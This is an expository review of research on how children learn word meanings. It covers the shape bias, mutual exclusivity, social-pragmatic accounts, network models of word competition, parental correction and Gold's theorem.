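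This is a reasonable interpretation, but the heap of pieces differed from the blicket in number as well as shape. Children who had learned to attend to both shape and number for solid things would find the heap easier to reject than a whole object of another shape. They would still need to know that number matters for objects and not for gel, so an associationist would have to add this to what children learn.

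### Shape as a clue to kind

Landau, Jones and Smith replied that they had always assumed children had a category of objects, and that their claim was about how children extend names within it. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992) answered in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* that names track kinds of object even within that category. Oranges, ball bearings and the moon are all round but have different names, while clocks, trees and telephones come in many shapes. People call a toy bear a "bear" because it represents one, just as they may point at a photograph and say "This is Jesse".

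Such examples make it hard to argue that nouns mean shapes, but they come from adult vocabulary, and a two-year-old could begin with a cruder rule. Soja and colleagues also cite Frank Keil's finding that five-year-olds think a porcupine remains a porcupine even if someone makes it look exactly like a cactus, but those children were much older than the ones who first show a shape bias. Soja and colleagues wrote that neither side yet had the evidence to decide.

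If the shape bias is a habit that names trigger, children should show it only when they hear a name, but if shape is a clue to kind, they should show it whenever they think about kinds, even without a name. The earlier comparisons had asked children what "goes with" an object, and a child could reasonably choose something of the same colour. Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?*, therefore added a question about kinds. They tested Hebrew-speaking children on four sets of objects, each with one match in shape, one in colour and one in material. The table gives the average number of shape matches out of four, where guessing would give 1.33.

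| Question | Three-year-olds | Two-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Which is also a "patoo"? | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Which is of the same kind? | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Which goes with this? | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Children favoured shape as strongly when asked about kinds as when asked about names. In another experiment, three-year-olds heard a fact about an object and chose which other object it applied to. They went by shape more often for facts relevant to the object's kind, such as which factory made it, than for facts such as "My uncle gave this to me" (2.7 against 2.0 out of four). However, 2.0 was above chance, and Diesendruck and Bloom admit that their explanation for this is ad hoc.

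The experiments count strongly against the idea that only a name can trigger the bias in children of this age. They do not show how it began, as Diesendruck and Bloom acknowledge. The two-year-olds, whose average age was two years and eight months, may have learned about shape from names and then applied this more widely. Results with younger infants are harder to explain in this way. Susan Graham and Diesendruck reported in 2010 that 15-month-olds who had seen an object make a sound when tapped expected objects of the same shape to do so too, more than objects of the same colour or material. Most children say few words at that age, so attention to shape may begin before learning nouns could do much to train it. But they have had more than a year to learn by sight and touch that things of the same shape tend to behave alike.

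Smith's training study also produced a result that is hard to reconcile with the kind account. The children who heard no names learned four categories, each with its own shape. If they thought of these as kinds, they should have learned that shape is a good clue to kind and used it when they later heard a new name, but they did not. A defender could reply that toddlers do not regard two matching toys as the same kind until someone gives them the same name. That may be right, but then names are an important part of how children learn which clues to use, as Smith claims.

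### Comparisons across languages and cultures

Children's experience also differs between cultures. Several studies have found a weaker shape bias among speakers of Japanese, Mandarin and Yucatec Maya than among English speakers. Researchers first suggested, in line with Quine's ideas, that children learn to distinguish objects from substances through English grammar, which marks countable nouns more systematically than the other three languages do.

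*The origins of the shape bias* (Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues, 2022) reviews several findings against this explanation. English and Mandarin speakers distinguish objects from substances equally well in tasks without words. People who speak both languages show a shape bias when tested in English but not when tested in Mandarin, although their concepts are the same. In English, "a dax" probably refers to an object, whereas the Mandarin equivalent could also refer to what the object is made of. Some of the difference between languages therefore comes from how people interpret the question. The difference may also emerge late. Kaveri Subrahmanyam and Hsin-Hua Chen reported in 2006 that three-year-olds favoured shape in both languages, while Mandarin-speaking four-year-olds and adults favoured material.

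Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed that the shape bias also depends on the objects around children. The function of a manufactured object, such as a cup, largely determines its shape but not its colour, so shape is a good guide to its name. Shape is less useful for naming plants, rocks and fruit. Children in industrialised countries may see far more manufactured objects than most children in human history did. To test the proposal, the researchers compared people in the United States with the Tsimane', who grow their own food in the Bolivian Amazon and have much less contact with markets.

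Each participant saw one novel object, such as an arch of blue yarn, heard a name for it, and chose another object with the same name. Each had only one trial, because people unused to experiments might respond differently after a few questions. Thirty American children with an average age of about five and a half showed a shape bias, but 37 Tsimane' children of similar age did not. In two further experiments, Tsimane' children had no preference for shape over material or colour, but avoided an object that had nothing in common with the example, so they evidently understood that the name should apply to something similar. Adults in the two countries differed in the same way.

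Tsimane' adults show no shape bias, which is hard to reconcile with an innate rule that names for solid objects follow shape, unless experience can override the rule almost completely. The result does not show which experience matters because, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out, the Tsimane' and the Americans differ in their languages and customs as well as in the objects around them. The American adults also saw photographs online while the Tsimane' adults handled real objects, though the children in both countries saw real ones. The experiments used a few simple shapes, and Tsimane' speakers might still rely on shape for more complex objects that look made for a purpose.

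The result is much less of a problem for the view that children look for kinds. Soja and colleagues had written in 1992 that a child is free to discover which visible features indicate an object's kind. A Tsimane' child could assume that a noun names a kind and learn from the plants and animals around her that shape alone is a poor clue to kind. In this version of nativism, the idea that objects come in kinds and that nouns name them is innate, but children learn the shape bias. Smith's training study doesn't test whether that idea is innate. The toddlers learned which property goes with names, but by 17 months they could already apply a name to more than one object, and the study gives no evidence about how they came to do so.

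## Whole objects, kinds and mutual exclusivity

A toddler who extends a name beyond one object has to work out which other objects it covers. One answer is Markman's taxonomic assumption, that a word covers things of the same kind. This assumption is somewhat surprising, because when young children group things for themselves, they often put together things from the same scene, such as a dog and its bone.

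### A new word and things of the same kind

In 1984 Markman and Jean Hutchinson tested whether hearing a name changes how children group things. They showed two- and three-year-olds a picture, such as a police car, and asked them to choose between another car and a policeman. Some children were asked to find another one that was the same. Others were told that the first picture was a "sud" and asked to find another sud. The children chose the thing of the same kind on 59 per cent of trials without the name, which is close to guessing, and on 83 per cent with it. Four- and five-year-olds took a harder test in which things of the same kind looked less alike. For example, they saw a dog and chose between a cat and a bone. Hearing a name raised their same-kind choices from 25 to 65 per cent.

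The children evidently thought that dogs and bones go together, but they did not expect a word to cover both. But two cars also have much the same shape, so the younger children could have been going by shape. Imai (1999), in *Constraint on word-learning constraints*, cites a study she and her colleagues did that set shape against kind. She concludes that children start with something closer to a shape bias, which gradually becomes an assumption about kinds. The result with dogs and cats fits her view, since those children were older.

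The assumption also leaves open how broad the kind is, so it would not settle whether "fep" means Dalmatian, dog or animal. *Children's hypotheses about word meanings* reports several experiments in which preschoolers showed no general preference for everyday categories such as "dog". They favoured such a category only when they could translate the new word into a familiar one.

Names may direct attention to kinds even earlier. Sandra Waxman and Dana Markow reported in 1995 that infants of about one year who heard a noun while playing with several toy animals were more interested in a vehicle afterwards than infants who heard no noun. The noun may have helped them notice what the animals had in common. The infants had little vocabulary from which to learn to expect nouns to name kinds, though they had been hearing speech for a year.

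### Whole objects

Even without a rule about words, children have a reason to favour whole objects, since these are what they see move and what they pick up. In Soja, Carey and Spelke's study, two-year-olds preferred whole objects when choosing something to play with, though less strongly than when they heard a name. A better test of Markman's assumption is whether children take a word to name a whole object when the speaker means a part.

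Markman and Gwyn Wachtel tested this with preschoolers in 1988. They pointed to a picture of an object with a prominent part, said a new word, and asked whether it meant the whole object or just the part. In one experiment, they first taught some of the children a name for the whole object. These children took the new word to mean the part about 85 per cent of the time, while children who knew no name for the object did so about a third of the time. Children who knew no name mostly answered as the whole-object assumption predicts, but knowing a name can override that assumption. George Hollich and colleagues later found that infants of 12 and 19 months also linked a new word with a whole two-part object rather than with its more striking part.

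"Whole object" is a vague description, because a room is also a whole thing with a shape. Lin and Dillon (2024), in *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees*, tested whether people expect a new noun to name an object or a place. They showed 36 children aged three and four a picture of a person in, for example, a dome-shaped room with a hexagonal block, and said "Here is a blicket!" The children then chose another blicket from two pictures. One showed the same shape of room with a different block, and the other showed the same block in a different room. Children might have chosen the block simply because it was in the foreground, so another 36 saw pictures with the same layout in which the "room" was an open box in the person's hands, and both candidates were objects.

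According to the researchers' statistical model, the children chose the matching block 76 per cent of the time when it stood in a room and 60 per cent of the time when it was in a box. The second figure was not reliably different from chance. Adults almost always chose the block when it was in a room, and about half the time when it was in a box. Being in the foreground therefore cannot explain the whole preference. The preference also depended on the sentence. When the children heard "The person is acorp a blicket", in which "acorp" sounds like a preposition, they no longer reliably favoured the block over the room.

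The evidence that names are special is weaker. In another experiment, children heard no name and had to find the matching picture. They tended to choose the block whether it was in a room or a box. Lin and Dillon interpret this as a general preference for the foreground, but they found no reliable difference when they compared the naming and matching experiments directly. They leave open where the preference comes from. In a collection of recorded conversations with children, 74 per cent of the 43 most common nouns named objects. Parents also tend to introduce objects by name ("It's a ball") and to mention places when talking about going somewhere ("Go to the kitchen"). A child could learn from this that a noun after "Here is a" probably names an object. Infants also handle objects long before they can move around rooms.

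### Mutual exclusivity

In their 1988 study, Markman and Wachtel also coined the term "mutual exclusivity" and tested for it with an existing task that has since become standard. Three-year-olds saw a familiar object, such as a cup, and one they could not name, such as a pair of tongs. When asked for the "dax", they chose the unfamiliar object about four times in five. Children who heard no name chose it only slightly more than half the time, so a preference for new objects explains little of the result.

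In *The development of a word-learning strategy*, Halberda (2003) tested when the effect begins, using 37 infants whose parents said they already knew "car", "ball" and "cup". Each infant saw two objects on separate screens, such as a car and a phototube (an electronic component). After three seconds of silence, a voice said "Look at that dax" or named a familiar object. Halberda measured how much the infant's looking shifted over the next four seconds. Infants of all ages looked more at the right object when they heard a familiar word. When they heard "dax", the 16 infants of about 17 months looked more at the phototube, the 10 of about 16 months showed no reliable change, and the 11 of about 14 months looked more at the car.

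A liking for the car doesn't by itself explain the youngest infants' shift, because another 11 infants of the same age, who heard "Look at that" without a name, didn't show it. The 14-month-olds also didn't improve with feedback. After every trial, the named object danced to music and the other disappeared, so each infant saw the right answer for "dax" six times.

Halberda suggests that mutual exclusivity may work by elimination. The child may reason that the word names either the car or the phototube, and that since it does not name the car, it must name the phototube. A 14-month-old might look at the car to rule it out and get no further. Children who simply matched a new word to the newest object should have no reason to look longer at the car. Halberda acknowledges, however, that any name might make an infant of that age think of a familiar object. The groups were small and the result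 for the oldest infants was barely statistically significant, so the exact ages are uncertain.

In *Use of the mutual exclusivity assumption by young word learners*, Markman, Wasow and Hansen (2003) tested infants aged 15 to 20 months, who heard a new word when the only object they could see was one they could already name. The infants generally resisted a second name for the object and tended to search for something else the word could refer to. Attraction to a visible new object cannot explain this, and some of these infants were younger than Halberda's oldest group.

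This timing is consistent with Markman's *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints*, which dates the start of rapid word learning to about 18 months. But by that age, infants could also have learned the mutual exclusivity assumption from their first words. The assumption could not have helped them much with those words, because they can't exclude an object until they know its name.

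### Age, vocabulary and a second language

*The role of developmental change and linguistic experience* (Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, 2020) combined 146 results from 48 papers. In most of the experiments, children chose between familiar and unfamiliar objects. In others, both objects were unfamiliar, and the experimenter named one with a new word, then asked for the other with a second new word. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations above chance.

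| Children | Results | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical development, with a familiar object | 101 | 1.37 (1.00 to 1.75) |
| Typical development, both objects unfamiliar | 18 | 1.29 (0.69 to 1.89) |
| Learning two or more languages | 12 | 0.57 (−0.13 to 1.28) |
| Autism, Down syndrome, language impairment, late talking or hearing loss | 15 | 1.46 (0.64 to 2.27) |

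These averages are not directly comparable, because the groups differed in age and the effect grows with age. For typically developing children in the standard test, the fitted curve implies an effect of about 0.3 at 18 months, 0.9 at two years and 1.8 at three. The curve crosses zero at about 15 months, roughly the age at which Halberda's infants changed from looking at the car to looking at the phototube. The effect also grew with age when both objects were unfamiliar, so better knowledge of familiar words cannot be the only cause.

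An effect of age could come from maturation or experience. To separate the two, Lewis and colleagues tested 154 two- and three-year-olds on a tablet. The children chose correctly on 84 per cent of trials with one familiar object and 77 per cent of trials with none. Those who scored higher on a 20-word vocabulary test did better, and age made no detectable difference after controlling for vocabulary.

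That is suggestive, but the vocabulary test asked children to match a word to one of four pictures. A child who didn't know "harp" could still find it by ruling out the three pictures she could name, so using mutual exclusivity would make her vocabulary seem larger. Children who paid more attention to the tablet would also do better on both tests.

Lewis and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence of a cause. They showed 110 children aged two to four an unfamiliar object and named it once, twice or three times. Then they asked for the "zot", a new name, and let the child choose between that object and a second unfamiliar one. In their fitted model, a child of average age has roughly a 46 per cent chance of choosing the second object after one naming and a 69 per cent chance after three. The more firmly a child links a name to one object, the less likely she is to give that object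 another name. This does not show where the tendency came from, since a child with an innate assumption that each object has only one name would also need to know the first name to apply it.

Bilingual children can help test where mutual exclusivity comes from, because almost everything around them has two names. Krista Byers-Heinlein and Janet Werker reported in 2009 that infants of 17 and 18 months showed a clear effect if they heard one language, a marginal one if they heard two, and none if they heard three. Vocabulary size did not explain the difference. In 2013 the same researchers found that bilingual infants who knew few words with the same meaning in both languages showed the effect, while those who knew many did not.

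We would expect this if children learn from their vocabulary how often things have a single name. It is also possible that the assumption is innate and bilingual infants learn to relax it, or that infants with a weaker assumption find it easier to learn both names. The meta-analysis adds little certainty, because after allowing for age, the difference between monolingual and multilingual children fell just short of the conventional threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06). Experience evidently affects how strong mutual exclusivity is, but it is less clear that experience creates it.

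### What the speaker means

Eve Clark, Paul Bloom and Michael Tomasello explain these results without special assumptions about words. On their social-pragmatic account, a child learns a word by working out what the speaker means, much as she works out what someone wants from where they reach. Clark thinks children rely on the principles that speakers of a language use the same words for the same things and that a difference in words indicates a difference in meaning. A child who sees a cup and some tongs and hears "dax" can reason that a speaker who wanted the cup would have said "cup".

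The same account can explain the other two assumptions. An adult who holds up a rabbit and says one word probably wants to talk about the rabbit, since she would do something more specific to draw attention to its ear. She probably also wants to teach the child a word that works for other rabbits. Children also learn words for parts, actions and particular people, and the advantage of this explanation is that a child who follows the speaker's purpose does not need a separate rule for each of these exceptions.

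Dare Baldwin's experiments in the early 1990s are among the best evidence that infants use a speaker's attention to work out what a word names. An infant played with one new toy while an experimenter looked at another in a bucket and said something like "It's a modi". Infants of 18 and 19 months learned the word as the name of the toy in the bucket. If they had linked it to whatever they were looking at, they would have attached it to the toy in their hands. Slightly younger infants didn't attach the name to either toy.

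Two-year-olds can even learn an object's name when neither they nor the speaker can see the object. *LA Word learning biases* describes a study by Nameera Akhtar and Tomasello in which an adult first showed children several objects and their hiding places, without naming the objects. Later she said "Let's find the toma", went to a toy barn and could not open it. The children learned that "toma" meant the object in the barn. In another experiment by the same two researchers, children of about 27 months heard a new word while a nameless object performed a nameless action. They took the word to name whichever was new to the situation, the object or the action, whereas the whole-object assumption would have favoured the object in both cases.

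Children can also rule out an object because of what the speaker seems to mean. Susanne Grassmann and colleagues had an adult look at a new object and excitedly say a new word. Two-year-olds usually took the word to name that object. If the adult had already played with the object alongside the child, the children more often looked for something else, presumably because they didn't expect the adult to be excited about a familiar object. Mutual exclusivity could not have ruled the object out, because it had no name.

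Gil Diesendruck and Lori Markson made the most direct comparison in 2001. They gave three-year-olds either a name for one of two new objects or a fact about it, and then asked for the object that went with a different name or fact. The children chose the other object in both cases. With facts, this preference disappeared if the person asking had not been there when the child learned the first fact. The child then had less reason to think that this person would have used that fact to ask for the first object. An assumption that each thing has only one name does not apply to facts, so it cannot explain this result.

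However, three-year-olds may use social reasoning for a task that younger children handle differently. In 2007 Jason Scofield and Douglas Behrend reported that two-year-olds excluded the first object when they heard a second name, but not when they heard a second fact. Defenders of the social-pragmatic account can reply that everyone is supposed to know a word, whereas only some people know a particular fact, but they must then assume that two-year-olds understand this distinction. Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan (2016), in *Flexible use of mutual exclusivity*, found that children failed to accept two names for one object when they heard only recordings of the speakers. The researchers concluded that the ability to relax mutual exclusivity depends on using conversational context and is still developing at that age.

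Many autistic children have difficulty inferring what other people intend, so a purely social-pragmatic account predicts that they will also struggle with mutual exclusivity. Melissa Allen Preissler and Carey tested this in 2005. Autistic children did poorly on a task like Baldwin's, in which they had to follow the speaker's attention, but were as good as typically developing two-year-olds at choosing the unnamed object for a new word. In 2011 Ashley de Marchena and colleagues tested older autistic children with both names and facts, and found that exclusion was stronger for names. Performance with names correlated with vocabulary size, while performance with facts correlated with social skills.

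These studies are strong evidence that a child can exclude named objects without much insight into the speaker's intentions. They don't show how other children do it, because autistic children may do it differently. The meta-analysis is less informative here, since it combines autism with several conditions that do not impair social reasoning. The effect in this combined group was also smaller than in typically developing children, after allowing for age.

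### Competition between words

An associative learner can show mutual exclusivity without a rule for it or any insight into intentions, but only if words compete for objects. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, objects compete to predict each word. When a child first hears "dax", neither the car nor the phototube is associated with that word, so the rule predicts a tie. Blocking doesn't help, because it keeps a second object from becoming associated with the same word, while mutual exclusivity requires keeping a second word from becoming associated with the same object.

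Suppose instead that each object has a fixed share to divide among all the words the child has heard. A common formula gives a word with strength *s* a share proportional to *e*ˢ. Let the words be "car", "ball", "cup" and "dax". "Car" has a strength of 4 for the car, and every other strength that matters here is 0. The shares for "dax" are then

car: 1 / (e⁴ + 3) ≈ 0.017

phototube: 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

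A learner who chooses the object with the larger share will choose the phototube, which is ahead by about 14 to 1. If she had just learned "car", with a strength of 1, the phototube would be ahead by only 1.4 to 1. The preference therefore grows as the familiar name becomes better known, as it did in Lewis and colleagues' second experiment.

The calculation also resembles Clark's reasoning. A word's share for an object can be read as the probability that a speaker would use that word for it, and "dax" is not matched to the car because a speaker who meant the car would probably have said "car". A network can do this calculation without representing speakers, so the behaviour alone cannot show whether a child is thinking about them.

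Standard neural networks for classifying images also make words compete, but their training works against mutual exclusivity. Such a network has an output for every name it can give. After each training example, the learning rule raises the output for the correct name and lowers the others. If "dax" is never the correct name during training, every example lowers its output a little, and the network in effect learns not to call anything a "dax". A new object shares some features with familiar ones, so the network gives it a familiar name.

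Kanishk Gandhi and Brenden Lake demonstrated this in 2020 with several standard neural network designs. As training went on, the networks gave less probability to unused names when the input was new. The same year, Kristina Gulordava, Thomas Brochhagen and Gemma Boleda trained networks to match words with objects across scenes, and had them choose an object for a new word. The networks did better if words competed for objects, either during training or when choosing.

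The designer supplied the competition in these successful models, so an empiricist cannot claim that they learned mutual exclusivity from nothing. But competition is a much more general bias than an assumption about names. A network can also learn that assumption from experience. In 2019 Lake trained one on many small tasks that each paired words with meanings one-to-one, with the pairings changing from task to task. In a new task, it used elimination to interpret a word whose meaning it had not been shown. It had learned something about pairings in general, like the learner who opens many bags of marbles.

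### When the assumptions have to give way

Imai points out that a child would need to suspend each of Markman's assumptions to learn some ordinary words: the taxonomic assumption for proper names, the whole-object assumption for names of substances, and mutual exclusivity for words such as "animal", which apply to things that already have a name. Two-year-olds know words of all these sorts, so they must have some way of telling when an assumption does not apply.

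English grammar provides some of the clues. In 1984, Susan Gelman and Marjorie Taylor gave two-year-olds a new word for a stuffed animal. Children who heard "This is a dax" extended the word to similar animals, but those who heard "This is Dax" kept it for that one toy. When the object was not an animal, children who heard "This is Dax" chose at random. This suggests that they did not expect such objects to have proper names, and so were relying on what they knew about animals as well as on grammar.

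Bloom has argued that a child who understands the difference between individuals, kinds and substances, and knows how grammar marks it, needs neither the whole-object nor the taxonomic assumption. Japanese is a hard case for this proposal because the sentence "Kore wa dax desu" can mean "This is a dax", "This is dax" or "This is Dax". If children depended on grammar to choose between these meanings, those learning Japanese should be unable to tell which one is intended.

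Imai and Dedre Gentner compared children learning English and Japanese, using English wording that also left open whether a new word named an object or a substance. From the age of two, both groups extended a word for a complex object, such as a porcelain lemon juicer, to other things of the same shape. They did this much less for a substance such as hair gel. The groups differed when the evidence was less clear. English-speaking children treated the word for a kidney-shaped lump of wax as the name of an object, while Japanese children chose at random. When gel was arranged in an interesting shape, Japanese children consistently extended the word to the same material, while English-speaking children were unsure. Neither group applied the whole-object assumption to everything, and the language they were learning influenced when they applied it.

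Japanese children can also use the names they already know to work out what a new word means. Imai and Etsuko Haryu found that two-year-olds tended to take a new word for an unfamiliar animal as the name of its kind. If they already had a word for an animal's kind, they tended to take the new word as a proper name. Mutual exclusivity gave them a reason to look for a meaning other than the kind.

Mutual exclusivity is less helpful for learning "animal". A child who has only heard "dog" for dogs and "animal" for creatures she can't name could conclude that dogs are not animals. More examples of unfamiliar animals would fit this conclusion equally well. She needs someone to use both words for the same dog, or to tell her that a dog is a kind of animal.

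## How much correction children get and what it can teach

An adult can tell a child in one sentence that dogs are animals. If children heard many corrections like this and learned from them, they could learn concepts with weaker innate biases. Researchers have asked whether children receive corrections, whether they use them, and whether they could learn without them. The answers differ between errors in word meaning, such as calling a cow "doggie", and errors in grammar, such as saying "mouses" for "mice".

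### "No, that's a cow"

Suppose a toddler points at a cow and says "doggie", and her father answers "No, that's a cow". If she takes this as a comment on the name, she learns that the animal is a cow, not a doggie. This rules out any meaning of "doggie" that includes the animal, such as "four-legged animal", and any meaning of "cow" that excludes it.

The cow differs from the family dog in its size, its hooves, its sound and the field it stands in, and her father has not told her which of these matters. If she decides that size matters, she may go on to call a cat "doggie" and a Great Dane "cow". As far as she knows, "cow" could also mean any farm animal, anything with black and white patches, or this one cow.

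A bare "no" would tell her less than "no" followed by the right word. With the eight toys, a word could have any of 256 meanings, so there are 65,536 possible pairs of meanings for two words. Hearing "no" about one toy halves that number, while hearing "no" and the right word cuts it to a quarter. A bare "no" is also ambiguous, because her father might be objecting to her pronunciation or to her climbing the fence. When he supplies another name, it is much clearer that the name was the problem.

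She learns more from the correction if she assumes mutual exclusivity. She can then infer that no dog she knows is a cow, and that any animal she later hears someone call a cow is not a dog. This lets her narrow her meaning of "doggie" by listening to people talk about cows, even if nobody corrects her again.

She may already have known what "doggie" means. Some toddlers who call a cow "doggie" will still pick out the dog when asked to find the doggie. They seem to be using the nearest word they have, and need to learn the word "cow" from the father's answer.

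### Chromium and mauve

In a well-known experiment on learning from contrast, published by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett in 1978, a teacher showed three-year-olds two trays, one red and one olive green but otherwise identical, and said "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The children did better than a control group on later tests of the word, and some of what they had learned from a single hearing lasted seven to ten days. *Interactions between mutual exclusivity and lexical contrast in word learning* (Skolnick, 2003) describes this experiment and those that followed.

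Carey and Bartlett concluded that the contrast with "red" had shown the children that "chromium" was a colour word. But the trays differed only in colour, so the children could have worked this out without the contrast. Tracy Heibeck and Markman tested this in 1987 with children aged two to four. Some heard "Get the beige one, not the blue one", and others heard "Get the beige one, not the other one". The two groups learned the colour word equally well. The original task was also easier because it used olive green, which 35 per cent of the control children picked for "chromium" without having heard the word before.

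Terry Au and Markman removed the second object. They showed three- and four-year-olds a single rattan square and told them it was not red and not green but mauve. The children were more likely to think "mauve" meant the material than the colour, and they did no better than children who heard only "This is mauve".

Neither of these experiments corrected anything the child had said. In 1990 Au and Deborah Laframboise asked children aged three to five what they would call the colour, and if a child said "purple", they replied "It's not purple, it's mauve". Children who heard their own word rejected usually learned that "mauve" was a colour. Those who heard a different colour word rejected, as in "It's not green, it's mauve", tended to think "mauve" named the shape, as did children who heard no contrast.

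Skolnick explains the difference by mutual exclusivity. A child who thinks the object is purple already knows that it isn't green, so "not green" tells her nothing. She still has a name for the colour, so she looks for something else that "mauve" could mean. When the adult rejects "purple", she no longer has a name for the colour and can accept "mauve" as one. Au and Laframboise suggested another possible explanation, that "not green" is an odd thing to say to someone who never said the object was green. Both explanations imply that a correction works best when it addresses the child's own guess.

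Skolnick's own experiment, an undergraduate thesis with 72 four-year-olds, supports a role for mutual exclusivity. Children learned the colour word more readily if they heard their own word corrected or if they already had a name for the object's shape, but the two together helped no more than either alone. *What constrains children's learning of novel shape terms?* (2007) reports that correction also helped in a five-week study, in which three-year-olds learned words such as "concave". Those who heard their own word corrected ("This is concave, it is not square") learned more than those who heard other kinds of contrast.

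### What parents correct

Parents don't correct every mistake a child makes, though an experimenter can. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published the classic study of parents' reactions in 1970, using recordings of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at home. They looked at when parents expressed approval, for example by saying "That's right", and when they expressed disapproval. The parents' reactions depended on whether what the child said was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. When Eve said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", her mother agreed. When Sarah said "There's the animal farmhouse", which is grammatical, her mother corrected her because the building was a lighthouse. Brown and Hanlon found it strange that children raised this way grow up to speak grammatically but not to be especially truthful.

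The study is evidence, though from only three families, that explicit approval and disapproval are a poor guide to grammar. It does not show that children get no correction, as many people citing it have claimed. Parents did correct mistakes about words or facts, such as calling a lighthouse a farmhouse. The father's reply about the cow is a correction of this sort.

Parents might still react to grammar in less obvious ways. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Rebecca Treiman and Maita Schneiderman reported in 1984 that mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21 per cent of their children's ungrammatical sentences, often correcting the mistake, and 12 per cent of the grammatical ones. Feedback like this is sometimes called noisy, because a repetition can follow either kind of sentence.

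Suppose a child knows these two rates and starts out thinking that a sentence is as likely to be grammatical as not. The probability that the sentence is ungrammatical rises to 64 per cent if her mother repeats it and falls to 47 per cent if her mother doesn't. On average, the child would have to say an ungrammatical sentence about 90 times before she could be 95 per cent sure that it was wrong.

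Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, did a similar calculation and got a similar figure. A child would have to repeat the same sentence more than 85 times, which no child would do. He also argued that no type of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error. Some of the apparent feedback may be an artefact of how researchers classify replies. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so the sentences they repeat exactly from a child will nearly always be grammatical, whether or not the parents care about grammar. Marcus concluded that children must have some internal way to get rid of their errors.

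The figure of 85 treats each sentence separately, so it is a weaker objection to learning from correction than it seems. A child who leaves out "the" in hundreds of different sentences could combine the reactions to all of them. But she would have to recognise that the sentences share a mistake, which requires some of the grammar she is trying to learn. Marcus's point about coverage is harder to answer, because if some children learn a rule without a given type of feedback, that feedback can't be necessary for learning it.

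### What children do with the corrections

His calculation also counts only whether a parent repeated the sentence, not what the parent said. In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, Chouinard and Clark (2003) followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. They looked for replies that were reformulations, in which an adult restates in conventional form what the child seems to have meant. For example, a French two-year-old talking about a lorry's tyres said "neus" instead of "pneus". His mother replied that yes, it had "pneus", and he repeated the word correctly.

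Adults reformulated children's sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated sentences without errors. They reformulated about 40 to 60 per cent of the errors the children made before the age of three and a half, with similar rates for mistakes of pronunciation, word endings, word choice and sentence structure. Like "No, that's a cow", a reformulation supplies the right form. It also shows where the mistake was, because the adult's version differs from the child's at that point.

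The children repeated the corrected part, acknowledged the reformulation with a "yeah", or objected when the adult had misunderstood them. These reactions are good evidence that children notice reformulations, but not that they learn from them, since a child can repeat a word correctly and get it wrong again the next day. An experiment Matthew Saxton published in 1997 is better evidence of learning. He taught children made-up verbs with irregular past tenses, and they learned the past tenses better when an adult supplied the correct form right after the child's own mistake than when they only heard the correct forms.

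Parents also react when they don't understand a child. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, a large study of recorded conversations, found that caregivers were more likely to ask for clarification after an ungrammatical sentence and to say something like "okay" after a grammatical one. Children's next attempts were more grammatical after a request for clarification. But a child who can improve a sentence when someone says "What?" must already partly know the better form, so these repairs are only weak evidence that she has learned any grammar from the question.

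The effect of one type of feedback is difficult to isolate because every child receives several types, and withholding one for years would be unethical. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used small language models in place of children. They first trained the models on up to ten million words of speech addressed to children. They then trained other models to predict how a caregiver would react to a child's sentence, and used these predictions to score the language models' sentences. Finally, they trained the language models further to make high-scoring sentences more likely. The table gives the estimated change in the percentage of grammatical sentences.

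| Reaction that the score favoured | Models trained on 1 million words | Models trained on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the structure of the child's sentence | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Not asking for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging the sentence ("okay") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Responding with positive emotion | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

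The improvement in the first row does not require deliberate teaching, because parents are competent speakers and so are more likely to reuse a structure if it is grammatical. The decline in the last row may be due to reformulations, in which a parent restates a child's mistake correctly. The reply stays close to the child's meaning, so the mistake gets a high score. The score also leaves out the corrected sentence, which the child could have learned from. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) found that language models learn more efficiently when they receive corrected versions, but warned against applying this to children, who hear far fewer of them.

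None of the caregiver scores reliably improved the models on standard tests of grammar, in which a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, an earlier study that used only clarification requests, had the same outcome. The method can raise results on these tests, since a score that directly targeted grammatical errors did so. The models may therefore have learned to produce safer sentences without learning any new rules. The tests could also have missed an improvement, because they concentrate on other types of error than leaving out a required element, which Fourtassi (2026) reports is involved in at least 40 per cent of children's grammatical errors.

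Caregivers' reactions carry some information about grammar, and children attend to at least some of it. It is less certain that children depend on it, because they might be able to learn the same things from what they hear.

### Gold's theorem

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes a child who learns English but also accepts sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Her grammar allows every English sentence as well as these extra ones, so everything she hears is consistent with it. Without correction, it seems, she would never find out that the extra sentences are wrong.

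E. Mark Gold's theorem of 1967 is often taken as a mathematical proof of this. It uses the following definitions:

- A language is a set of sentences, and a sentence is a finite string of symbols from a fixed, finite alphabet.
- A text for a language is an endless sequence that contains every sentence of the language at least once and nothing else.
- A learner is a rule that guesses a language after each sentence. It identifies a language in the limit if, on every text for that language, it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess again.
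- A class of languages is identifiable in the limit if a single learner can identify every language in it.

The theorem is that no class containing all finite languages and at least one infinite language is identifiable in the limit. (In Gold's version, a computer program must be able to generate the text, and the learner gives its guess as a program that lists the sentences of the language.)

To see why, let the sentences be "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. The infinite language contains all of them, and the finite languages include {a}, {a, aa} and {a, aa, aaa}. Repeat "a" to any learner until it guesses {a}. If it never does, it has failed on a text for {a}. If it does, repeat "aa" until it guesses {a, aa}, then do the same with "aaa" and each longer sentence in turn.

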